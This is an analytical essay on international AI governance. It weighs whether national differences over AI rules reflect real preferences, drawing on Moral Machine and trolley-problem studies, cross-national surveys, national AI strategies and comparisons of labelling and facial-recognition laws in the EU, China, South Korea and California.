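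Governments can also misunderstand each other. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that people often underestimate how much mistrust between cultures comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. They drew partly on a 2019 workshop for scholars from Britain, China and Japan, many of whom already worked across borders and so may have been inclined to agree. Their more modest claim, that people can sometimes agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about the principle behind it, is easier to accept.

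A rule for AI developers costs a country with large AI companies far more than one that imports all its AI, so the first country has a real reason to want a weaker rule. But a government may also choose its standards to take business from foreign companies. Princeton University (2021) summarises a model by Gene Grossman, Philip McCalman and Robert Staiger in which countries agree to abolish tariffs but stay free to set product standards. Each government then has a strong incentive to burden imports but not its own companies, so that more companies set up at home. Requiring the same standards for domestic and foreign goods doesn't fully solve the problem, because a government can choose standards that suit only its own companies.

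These governments disagree about who profits, which is a distributive conflict and not a difference in national preferences about safety or ethics. One sign of this would be a government that dropped its ethical objections as soon as its own companies led the market.

### Legitimate diversity or a universal floor?

Even if a disagreement is sincere, other countries may not have to accept it. Rodrik, among the strongest defenders of national diversity, argues that countries assess risks differently and have different ideas of what businesses owe to workers, customers and communities, so they end up with different standards, none obviously better than the rest. He would also let democracies make their own mistakes. He writes that the European Union may be deluded in banning beef from cattle treated with hormones, but that an international body that overruled the ban would undermine democracy.

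Rodrik does allow countries to live by their own moral standards, but not to impose them on others. A country may refuse imports made with slave labour, for example, because it bears most of the economic cost itself. By the same reasoning, a country could refuse to buy facial recognition software trained on photographs taken without consent, but it could not order other countries to do the same.

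Rodrik also infers a "strong revealed demand" for diversity from how countries behave. That evidence is weaker where spillovers are large. The relaxed country stays out whether spillovers are small or large, but it does so because it wants something different only when they are small.

Others argue that human rights set a floor below which no country may go. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes human rights as an existing and flexible baseline for governing AI. The philosopher Michael Walzer sets the floor very low, with a "minimal universal code" that covers rights such as freedom from slavery, genocide and arbitrary killing. According to the Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), governments accused of violating these rights seldom admit it, and those that do seldom defend themselves on cultural grounds. This suggests that countries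 share the floor, or at least that governments do not want to be seen rejecting it.

Beyond a shared moral minimum, the Carnegie Council finds that cultures often differ more over which rights come first than over what the rights are. An AI system that selected people to kill because of their ethnicity would plainly break Walzer's minimal moral code, but countries can reasonably differ over how long a shop may keep its customers' data.

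The hard cases, such as mass surveillance, lie in between. *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) warns that people with bad intentions can use culture as an excuse, claiming that their society has no tradition of privacy or that it values state intervention more. But the paper also argues that a human rights approach to AI is incomplete if it ignores cultural values. Coeckelbergh takes a similar position. He points out that people have used human dignity to argue both for and against care robots for the elderly, so agreeing on the word doesn't settle much. He favors looking for common ground through dialogue and denies that cultural difference excuses a failure to look for it. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, calls replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem.

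Countries that resist common standards can also draw on human rights law, which includes a right to take part in cultural life. The UN declared a right to development in 1986, so a poor country that opposes an AI rule because it would slow growth can appeal to human rights, just as the rule's supporters can. Kriebitz and colleagues note, however, that some Western states are reluctant to accept the right to development as binding.

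The test for free-riding cannot settle this dispute. Suppose a government sincerely wants to watch all its citizens and the practice has no effect abroad. It would refuse a ban even if refusing meant losing the ban's benefits, so under the test its refusal is a real difference in preferences, and by Oates's reasoning it should be free to set its own policy. But a right protects a person even when the government, or most of the population, prefers to violate it, so a sincere refusal can still be wrong.

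Economists have a different argument for a common minimum. *Tobin Meets Oates* finds that when people care about what others receive, a minimum that local governments may exceed is often the most efficient arrangement. Alesina and colleagues study such a minimum for countries. In the three-country example with a spillover of 0.1, their formulas give a minimum of 1.63, and the cautious country adds 2.04 of its own. All three countries do better than they would alone, whereas two of them rejected a single common level of 2.

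With a spillover of 0.5, the minimum falls to zero because the moderate country can rely on the cautious country's effort and votes for no minimum. The cautious country then gets a payoff of 1.545, instead of the 3.545 it would get if every country had to make an effort of 2. Voting on a minimum therefore works well for standards that mostly protect people at home, but badly for standards that protect everyone.

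### Whose preferences does a government represent?

In the model, α belongs to a "representative individual", so a government cannot misrepresent its people, although real governments can. Suppose most citizens have an α of 4, but their government listens to AI companies and acts as if α were 1. With a spillover of 0.1, the government will reject a common level of 2 as too strict, while most of its citizens would think it too weak.

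Such influence can be uneven. Rodrik notes that in American records of lobbying on trade, drug manufacturers and their association come first by a wide margin, and labour unions are far behind industry groups. Some political scientists argue that international rules are useful because they help governments resist lobbies at home. Rodrik replies that large companies also shape those rules, including the ones on patents and banking. If he is right, a government that accepts a common AI standard may be representing its companies as much as one that refuses.

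Rivalry can also affect which values a government says it holds. Coeckelbergh notes that the United States and the EU talk about human rights in the context of their competition with China, while China stresses social stability and rejects Western approaches. He thinks this kind of politics is a larger obstacle to a global ethics of AI than culture. If a government mentions a value mainly when criticising a rival, that is weak evidence of what its people want.

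Rodrik proposes that international rules should mostly cover how governments make decisions and let each government decide for itself. A government might have to publish its reasons, hear from everyone affected and use scientific evidence. He expects such rules to help only somewhat, but they would make a refusal easier to interpret. A government that rejected an AI standard after an open debate would have a stronger claim to speak for its country than one that gave no reasons.

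Even when people can debate a policy openly, the outcome favours the majority. If 90% of a country's people support facial recognition that police use mainly on the other 10%, the national preference is clear, but the people under surveillance do not share it.

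## Do people in different countries want different things from AI?

People in two countries can want opposite things from AI, as when most people in one want to allow a practice that most people in the other want to ban. They can also want the same thing to different degrees, as when both want safer AI but people in one country would give up more for it.

Countries that want the same thing can still fail to agree on a common standard if some want it more strongly than others. In the three-country example, every country valued safety, but two of them rejected the common level when spillovers were small. The problem is more serious when countries want opposite things, because they might not even agree on a broad principle.

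### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. The decisions came from visitors to a website, the Moral Machine, which the researchers opened in June 2016. In one dilemma, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

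A session had 13 dilemmas, and each group at risk had between one and five members. The website varied nine factors: whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. Because the website combined these factors at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered on its own.

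Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In dilemmas about age, they saved the younger group roughly three-quarters of the time, 49 percentage points more often than the older group.

Nearly 493,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices, and none of these traits divided people into groups with opposite preferences. For example, both men and women tended to save women, though the tendency was stronger among women.

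Nationality mattered more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some other places with French influence.

The same clusters appeared among people who relied only on the pictures, so translation probably doesn't explain them.

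People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving the young over the old than people elsewhere, and people in the Southern cluster had a much stronger one. The same was true of the preference for saving people of higher social status. People in the Southern cluster were also unusually keen to save women and fit people, and less keen to save humans over pets. People in all three clusters shared a moderate preference for saving those who crossed legally and a weak one for saving pedestrians over passengers.

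The countries differ mostly in how strong these preferences are. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled each preference to measure how far a country was from the average, so a country could score low on saving the young even if its people usually saved them. Their graph of this preference in 87 countries has a scale marked from 0.4 to 0.6, where 0 would mean no preference, so even the countries that favoured the young least seem to have favoured them clearly. People in nearly all countries also preferred to save women.

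The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its people's choices differed from those of Americans (a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives, and people in collectivistic countries had a weaker preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues think this split could be an important obstacle to a universal machine ethics.

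Preferences also varied with a country's economic conditions and institutions. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries treated rich and poor characters less equally. People who see everyone cross on red may judge it less harshly. Their tolerance could change as their country's institutions improve, so it is weak evidence of a deep difference in values.

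The visitors chose to take part and were not a representative sample of their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues describe them as similar to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people interested in driverless cars. Such people may differ less from country to country than their neighbours do, so the study could understate the differences between countries.

Even if countries really do disagree about self-driving cars, they could still agree on common standards for other kinds of AI. Rules for self-driving cars mainly protect people on a country's own roads, so Japan and Brazil could require cars to behave differently without endangering each other's people.

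### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

Visitors to the Moral Machine always had to let one group die, and they could not say that a car should ignore people's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made people look more willing to discriminate than they are. They surveyed 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom. About half had to choose which group to save, as on the website. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

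When people had to choose whether a car should save men or women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

Awad and colleagues pointed out in a reply to Bigman and Gray that only the first two options mentioned killing, which made equality sound more attractive. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second survey, of 843 Americans, where the third option was for cars to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. Most people still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people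 who broke it.

The reply also used new data from the Moral Machine. After a session, 585,531 visitors adjusted sliders to indicate how much each factor should matter. The middle position meant equal treatment, and it was the most common choice for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, the number of lives or crossing legally. Each slider started at the website's estimate of the visitor's preference, which may have influenced where people left it, although the results were similar among those who moved it.

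Both methods suggest that people don't want cars to consider sex, fitness or social status. Much of what makes the Southern cluster distinctive might therefore disappear if people could choose equal treatment, and countries that gave different answers on the website might accept a common rule that cars must ignore these features. Preferences about age are less clear, because most people chose equality in one study and favoured the young in the other. Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, so their results are weak evidence about the countries in the Eastern and Southern clusters.

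### How far do basic moral judgements differ?

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 people responded to three versions of an older moral puzzle, the trolley problem. A runaway rail car is about to kill five workers. In the first version, a man can divert it to another track, where it will kill one worker. In the second, he can divert it to a track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. In the third, he can push a large man in front of it.

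In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in the first version and least willing in the third, with country averages of 81%, 72% and 51% for the three versions. People everywhere seem to find it worse to use somebody's death as a means, and worse still to use physical force. They differ over how much worse, especially about pushing the man.

Americans were much more willing to sacrifice one person than people in China or Japan. But Americans were among the most willing in the West, and people in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East. Earlier studies that compared only the United States with China or Japan may therefore have exaggerated the gap between East and West. People debating AI can easily make the same mistake, because they often treat the United States and China as representatives of two civilisations.

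Small samples can also give misleading results. One earlier study found that Russians were less willing than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons to sacrifice one person, but a larger study did not find this difference between Russians and Americans.

People were less willing to make the sacrifice in countries where they have few chances to form new relationships. In Western experiments, people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, and Awad and colleagues suggest that a bad reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If they are right, some apparent differences in values may come from differences in what people feel able to say.

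Participants in this study also chose to take part, and about a third were young men with a college education. The puzzle asks what a man should do and does not mention a machine, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

### Safety or innovation?

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people directly which rules they want for AI, something moral judgements about accidents don't show. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

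They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and war. The features were:

- Aim: to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation.
- Author: governments or technology firms.
- Level: national or international.

For example, a person might have to choose between international safety rules developed by technology firms and national rules for innovation developed by a government. People had to give something up, whereas an ordinary poll would have let them support every good thing at once.

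Overall, people chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often if its aim was safety. They preferred governments to firms, and international to national rules, by about 3 points each. The table gives the differences for each country in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
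|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0* |
| South Africa | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 1* | 10 | −4 |

The first column contains no negative numbers, so none of the countries prefers less safety, but they differ greatly in how strongly they prefer more. The British preference for safety is more than ten times as strong as the Chinese one.

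These numbers understate how often people chose safety when the two proposals had different aims, because in about 43% of pairs both had the same aim. When the aims differed, the figures imply that people chose safety about 61% of the time overall, 69% in the United Kingdom and 51% in China. Even in the United Kingdom, nearly a third of these choices favoured innovation, so a government that rejects a strict standard can usually find many citizens who agree with it.

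The small preferences for safety in China and India may be due to chance, depending on how the researchers weight the answers. Few people with little education took part in India, so the researchers gave some of their answers up to 17 times the normal weight to make the sample resemble the population. This makes the Indian result less certain. If every answer counts equally, the preference is statistically significant in both countries but still small. With thousands of respondents, even a trivial difference can be significant.

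Some people probably answered carelessly, since only 61% passed a test of whether they were reading the questions to the end. But the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left out everyone who failed.

People who only weakly prefer safety over innovation may still support regulation. When the survey asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether AI requires regulation, the average answer was above the midpoint of 4 in every country, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. Many Chinese respondents seem to want regulation that also helps the industry grow. So even if a poll found strong support for regulation in both China and the United Kingdom, people in the two countries might not support the same standard.

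### Who should make the rules?

People in five of the seven countries prefer international rules on AI to national ones. The exceptions are China and the United States, the two countries with the most advanced AI. People in China prefer national rules, and Americans have no clear preference. But the differences between countries are modest. Judging by the figures, when proposals differed on this point, people chose international rules about 46% of the time in China and 56% of the time in South Africa, the country that favoured them most.

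People preferred international rules to national ones by 5 points for war, and by about 2 points for policing and the workplace. This is roughly the split Oates's reasoning would suggest, because military AI has larger effects abroad than software that manages office workers. However, people in China strongly preferred national rules for war, and Americans were again undecided.

Countries also differ over who should write the rules. People in China preferred governments to technology firms by 10 points, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to companies where governments are less able to manage complex technology. The 10-point figure may overstate support for government in China, where criticizing the state can be risky and people may answer less candidly.

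Despite these disagreements, people in China, Europe and the United States gave fairly similar support to a package of international safety rules made by governments. This package was the most popular across the seven countries combined. People in China most strongly favoured national government rules, whether aimed at safety or innovation.

### What do other surveys add?

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret 2022) examined when people want to restrict or ban an AI technology, and whether their reasons are moral, economic or both. According to The Living Library, a website that collects research on public policy, the study was a conjoint experiment in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China. Moral and economic features of AI systems both strongly affected people's choices. When people considered a ban, the weight they gave to moral concerns relative to economic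 ones varied considerably between countries. A person who opposes a ban on facial recognition may therefore care about privacy but care more about jobs.

Polls show that attitudes to AI differ by region. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review that draws on several large surveys, finds the most optimism about AI in Southeast Asia and more scepticism in North America and Europe. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, people in English-speaking countries and Western Europe were more likely to disagree that AI is worth its environmental cost. Some worries were widespread. Across the 32 countries, 46% said they would trust an AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers, and in 15 countries a majority said so.

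Optimism about AI is a poor guide to what rules people want, because someone can be excited about flying and still want strict safety rules for aircraft. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, no more than three in ten adults in any country surveyed were mainly excited about the growing use of AI, and in many countries a larger share were equally excited and concerned.

Many people have also heard little about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States told Pew that they had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Views in India and Kenya may change quickly as more people use AI, so a standard that suits people there now may not suit them in five years.

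Survey answers can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the country. In a 2025 YouGov survey of seven EU countries, between 55% and 73% of people in each country said effective regulation of AI was more important than encouraging its development. But in a survey of 21 countries for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that people would rather advance AI than protect the industries it affects. Although a government could quote whichever result suited its policy, the two are compatible, since a person can want strict safety tests without wanting to protect translation companies from competition.

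People's views of common standards also depend on whom they trust to write them. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that more people trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. Someone who wants strict rules might still reject an international standard because they think the United States or China would have too much influence over it. Writing the standard in a different way might overcome that distrust.

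People's trust in their own governments to regulate AI also varies widely, and it is highest in Southeast Asia. Stanford HAI puts it at 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, compared with an average of 54%. The United States had the lowest level of any country in the comparison, at 31%, so Americans' lack of enthusiasm for international rules is unlikely to reflect confidence in their own government.

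### Values, beliefs or a place in the AI industry?

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put less emphasis on safety because both countries have large AI sectors and are at earlier stages of economic development. A large AI sector alone cannot explain this, because the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany are also among the ten leading AI countries in the ranking they use, and people there had the strongest preferences for safety.

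Income fits the results better. The three high-income countries are at the top of the table, and India, the poorest of the seven, is near the bottom. But the World Bank puts China in the same income group as Brazil and South Africa, where people had much stronger preferences for safety. With only seven countries, more than one explanation can fit the results, though none fits perfectly.

Beliefs about risk probably account for part of the difference. People who thought AI was risky, or that its consequences were hard to predict, preferred safety to innovation more strongly than others did. Being on the political left or right made little difference. Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. They and the British may therefore value safety about equally but disagree about how dangerous AI is. If so, a serious accident could bring their preferences closer together.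 Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where major events have strongly affected what people want from regulation.

A country's place in the AI industry is a more convincing explanation for its people's views on international rules. China and the United States dominate the industry, so they have the most to lose from common limits. Lundgren and Tallberg note that people's views on trade and environmental policy also reflect their country's competitive position.

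People's general attitude to international cooperation also matters. Respondents said whether they thought a country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Those who agreed preferred international AI rules, while those who disagreed had almost no preference. Agreement was relatively high in Brazil and India, while Americans were more evenly divided. Americans may therefore be wary of international rules on any subject. Asking the same people about common rules for AI and for fishing could help separate the two explanations, because the United States has no comparable lead in fishing to protect.

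Preferences also differ within countries by social position. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these advantages. The advantaged group's preference for safety over innovation was about 8.5 points weaker. This group probably has more influence on governments, so a country's official position may be less cautious than the average citizen's.

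These results don't show what people would want if they could ignore other countries' behaviour. A Chinese respondent who chooses innovation may care little about the risks, or may fear that American companies will get ahead if China slows down. Only the first is a difference in national preferences. Researchers could test for the second by telling half of the respondents in each country that the United States, China and the EU had all adopted the same safety rule. If the gap between British and Chinese answers were smaller in that half, rivalry would explain part of it. If the gap were the same, differences in values, income or beliefs about risk would be a more likely cause.

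## How far do national AI principles and laws differ?

Governments have published AI plans since 2017, when Canada released what was probably the first national AI strategy. Most of these plans endorse the same few principles. The laws that followed also share many aims, but they differ greatly on who must do what and what happens to those who don't comply.

### Early agreement on principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found no principle that appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47.

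The organisations behind these guidelines disagreed about what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. To make AI more transparent, for example, some wanted developers to publish their source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations or their investments in AI. Data protection authorities and non-profit groups mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. The organisations also disagreed over whether developers, designers or the whole industry should be responsible for what an AI system does.

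Some of the principles conflict in practice. Developers can try to reduce bias by training AI on larger and more diverse datasets, but this is hard to combine with giving people more control over their data. Two governments could therefore endorse both fairness and privacy but make opposite choices about which to put first.

Jobin and colleagues grouped safety under avoiding harm, and in the guidelines harm mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury. Their count is therefore weak evidence about whether countries agreed on how to prevent a loss of control over AI.

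It is also weak evidence about national preferences. Companies wrote 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies only 18, and many of the disagreements were between companies and regulators, not between countries. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the documents, and none came from China or from any single country in Africa or South America. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the researchers included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, so they would have missed guidelines that existed only in Chinese.

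### What do national strategies have in common?

A newer study, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), covers many more governments. Faveri and Bhasin found 95 countries with an AI strategy and analysed the 74 strategies they could obtain in English. They counted updated strategies separately, so the 74 come from fewer than 74 countries.

The researchers first read the strategies to list recurring goals, approaches and principles. They then reread each strategy, recorded whether it contained each item, and copied out the passage that supported their decision. In Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, they counted new university courses and training grants as support for national AI research.

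| Item | Strategies that contain it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 (96%) |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 (92%) |
| Building national capacity | 61 (82%) |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 (80%) |
| Human dignity | Fewer than 35 |
| Diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation | Fewer than 30 |
| A focus on legislation and regulation | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 (31%) |
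| National security as a goal | 15 (20%) |

Few governments would publicly oppose the top items, such as research and ethics. Countries can also come into conflict because they want the same thing. If several hope to lead in AI, they have a reason to race, although some governments want to lead only in their region, as Kenya does in Africa.

The other 51 strategies don't necessarily reject human rights. Faveri and Bhasin coded goals separately from principles, and their list of principles also includes human rights. A government that treats rights as a limit on how it pursues AI, rather than a reason for pursuing it, could be missing from the 23 that list them as a goal. Others may already protect rights in their constitutions and see no need to repeat them in a plan for the AI industry.

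The gap over participation is harder to explain away, because a government that wants to consult the public about AI would probably mention it in its AI strategy. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without acting on it. But the same gap would appear if governments left the details to later laws.

Their sample also excludes strategies that were not in English. The text puts the number excluded at 11, but an appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as written in other languages. Six of these are in Spanish, from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay, so the results are least reliable for Latin America.

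Faveri and Bhasin also conclude that strategies became more alike after 2020. This is less certain than the overlap, because they charted how many strategies contained an item each year without adjusting for how many governments published one that year. The sample includes 18 strategies from 2019 and five from 2025, so an item present in every strategy in both years would seem to have become much less popular. They acknowledge the problem, but thought percentages would also mislead because some years had so few strategies.

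Priorities differ even among countries that share a regional strategy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, emphasizes diversity and inclusion more than most member countries do, while the members more often mention human rights and national security as goals. The Nordic and Baltic countries share broad ethical commitments but few practical goals. African countries follow the African Union's strategy most closely, especially on growth, ethical use and data protection.

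### Which principles do laws put into practice?

Strategies mostly describe what governments hope to do, whereas laws can force companies to change their behaviour. *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) compares 11 sets of AI rules from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. Global Trade Alert published the comparison in April 2024 and revised it that June to match the updated OECD principles.

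The researchers read the rules paragraph by paragraph, labelled each provision with one of more than 70 types of requirement, and assigned each type to an OECD principle. Accountability accounted for more than 40% of the requirements in the EU's AI Act and more than 30% of those in the American documents. China devoted more than 30% of its requirements to fairness, a larger share than elsewhere. Safety accounted for about 20% everywhere. Transparency's share was highest outside China, the EU and the United States, at more than 25%.

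These percentages show how governments divide their attention, but not how strict they are. Suppose one country has 10 rules, 5 of them about safety, and another has 100, 20 of them about safety. Safety makes up 50% of the first country's rules and only 20% of the second's, but the second has four times as many safety rules. Either country could also have one rule that matters more than all its others.

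The individual requirements overlap much less than the principles. Digital Policy Alert, the monitoring project behind the count, found 74 types of requirement, which the seven governments used 744 times in total. Only three types appeared in all seven places: data protection, non-discrimination and disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in only one or two.

The comparison also mixes law with advice. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* lists the documents behind the American and Chinese figures. The Chinese ones are binding regulations on generative AI, synthetic media and recommendation algorithms. The American ones are an executive order and two voluntary texts, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk management framework. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Canada's bill lapsed the same month, and South Korea's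 parliament had passed an AI law a few weeks earlier. The count therefore reflects what governments were considering in 2024 and is out of date as a guide to the law.

Countries that share a principle can also have very different rules. Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* finds that the ethical norms China published in 2021 largely match other countries' principles, including fairness, privacy and accountability. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overturn the socialist system. A Western government that accepted the norms would almost certainly still reject these rules.

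Giardini and Fritz (2024) conclude in *The Anatomy of AI Rules* that governments give different weight to the same principles, use different requirements to carry them out, and differ on the details even when they choose the same requirement. These details can be important, for example in rules on labelling AI-generated content.

### Who has to label AI-generated content?

The EU's AI Act divides transparency duties between the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. Under these rules, which the European Commission's *Article 50* reproduces, builders must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark on synthetic images, audio, video and text. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people, places or events. They must also disclose AI-generated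 text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The EU's transparency duties do not apply to people who use AI for private purposes, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Foreign companies must comply if people in the EU use the output of their systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

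China's labelling rules extend further, covering app stores and ordinary users as well as AI services. Four government agencies issued them jointly, and they took effect on 1 September 2025 (OCPL, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*). AI services must add hidden labels to a file's metadata, the information stored alongside its content. They must also add visible labels to content that could mislead or confuse the public (Inside Privacy, *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*). App stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling materials. Users must declare any AI-generated content they post (Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025).

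China's labelling rules leave punishment to other laws, so they have no single maximum fine. In February 2026, Chinese regulators announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, some of which impersonated public figures or reported events that never happened (TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026)). In April they acted against three apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI (TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026)). The measures included inquiries, warnings and orders to correct the problem, and regulators also punished the individuals responsible, according to China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

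China has separate rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, which take effect on 15 July 2026 according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Yang reports that an earlier draft required these services to tell users clearly that they were talking to an AI system, and to have a person take over if a user mentioned suicide or self-harm.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that develop AI or offer products based on it to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, label its output, and give clear notice when the output is hard to distinguish from reality. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Like the EU's rules, the Act can apply to foreign companies.

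The United States has no equivalent national law, but California has an AI Transparency Act. It covers only generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their developers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool that detects their own system's output. Text is exempt. Amendments in 2025 set the start date at 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules. Each violation can cost $5,000 a day. According to Fattahi (2026), in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, the law may not last because the federal government is trying to override state AI laws.

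| Place | Main labelling duty | Who has it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Hidden marks, plus disclosure of deepfakes and some text | Builders and professional users | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China | Hidden labels, plus visible ones where content could mislead | AI services, app stores and ordinary users | Depends on other laws |
| South Korea | Labels on output, with clear notice of realistic fakes | Businesses that develop or offer AI | 30 million won |
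| California | Hidden marks, plus the option of a visible label | Developers of systems with over a million monthly users | $5,000 per violation per day |

Suppose a student uses a popular app to make a realistic fake video of a politician and posts it for fun. In the EU, the app's developer must add a hidden mark, but the student doesn't have to tell anyone that the video is fake. In China, the app must label the video and the student must declare it. In South Korea, the company behind the app must make sure viewers are clearly notified, but the student doesn't have to do anything. In California, the app must offer a visible label, but the student can decline it. Viewers should see a label in China and South Korea, but in the EU or California they might need special software to detect any mark.

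The possible fines differ even more. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in the EU. In California, a single violation that lasted all year would cost it about $1.8 million. The Korean maximum would be trivial for such a company. But Chinese regulators can block a company's accounts or punish its managers, which may worry an executive more than a fine the company can easily afford.

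These laws differ too much to count as a common standard, but they could share a technical format. The EU, China and California all require hidden marks, and they could agree on how software should read those marks without agreeing on who must add a visible label or how large fines should be.

Similar rules need not reflect similar values, either. The European Commission justifies labels on AI-generated content as protection against deception and manipulation. Chinese regulators also want to stop deception, but they enforce labels alongside laws that restrict political speech. A mark identifying the service that generated a video can help voters recognise a fake, but it could also help a government trace satire.

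### When can police use facial recognition?

Governments disagree more deeply about facial recognition, because some ban uses that others allow. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

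A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though police can start before getting approval in an emergency. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed their own laws to permit them, so a member country can keep a complete ban. Police can still search recorded footage under other rules. Under the AI Act's transparency rules, organisations must normally tell people when AI sorts them into groups by their physical traits, but police lawfully investigating crimes need not.

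China's rules on facial recognition took effect in June 2025. They allow facial recognition cameras in public places if they are necessary for public security and a sign tells people about them. Police don't need a judge's approval to use them. The rules limit businesses more tightly than the state, and businesses must usually offer customers another way to identify themselves.

South Korea's AI Basic Act doesn't ban police use of facial recognition. It classes AI that analyses faces or fingerprints for criminal investigations as "high-impact", which brings duties such as managing risks and keeping a person in charge. In the United States, the rules vary by city and state. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, while Washington State lets police use it for continuous surveillance if they have a warrant or face an emergency.

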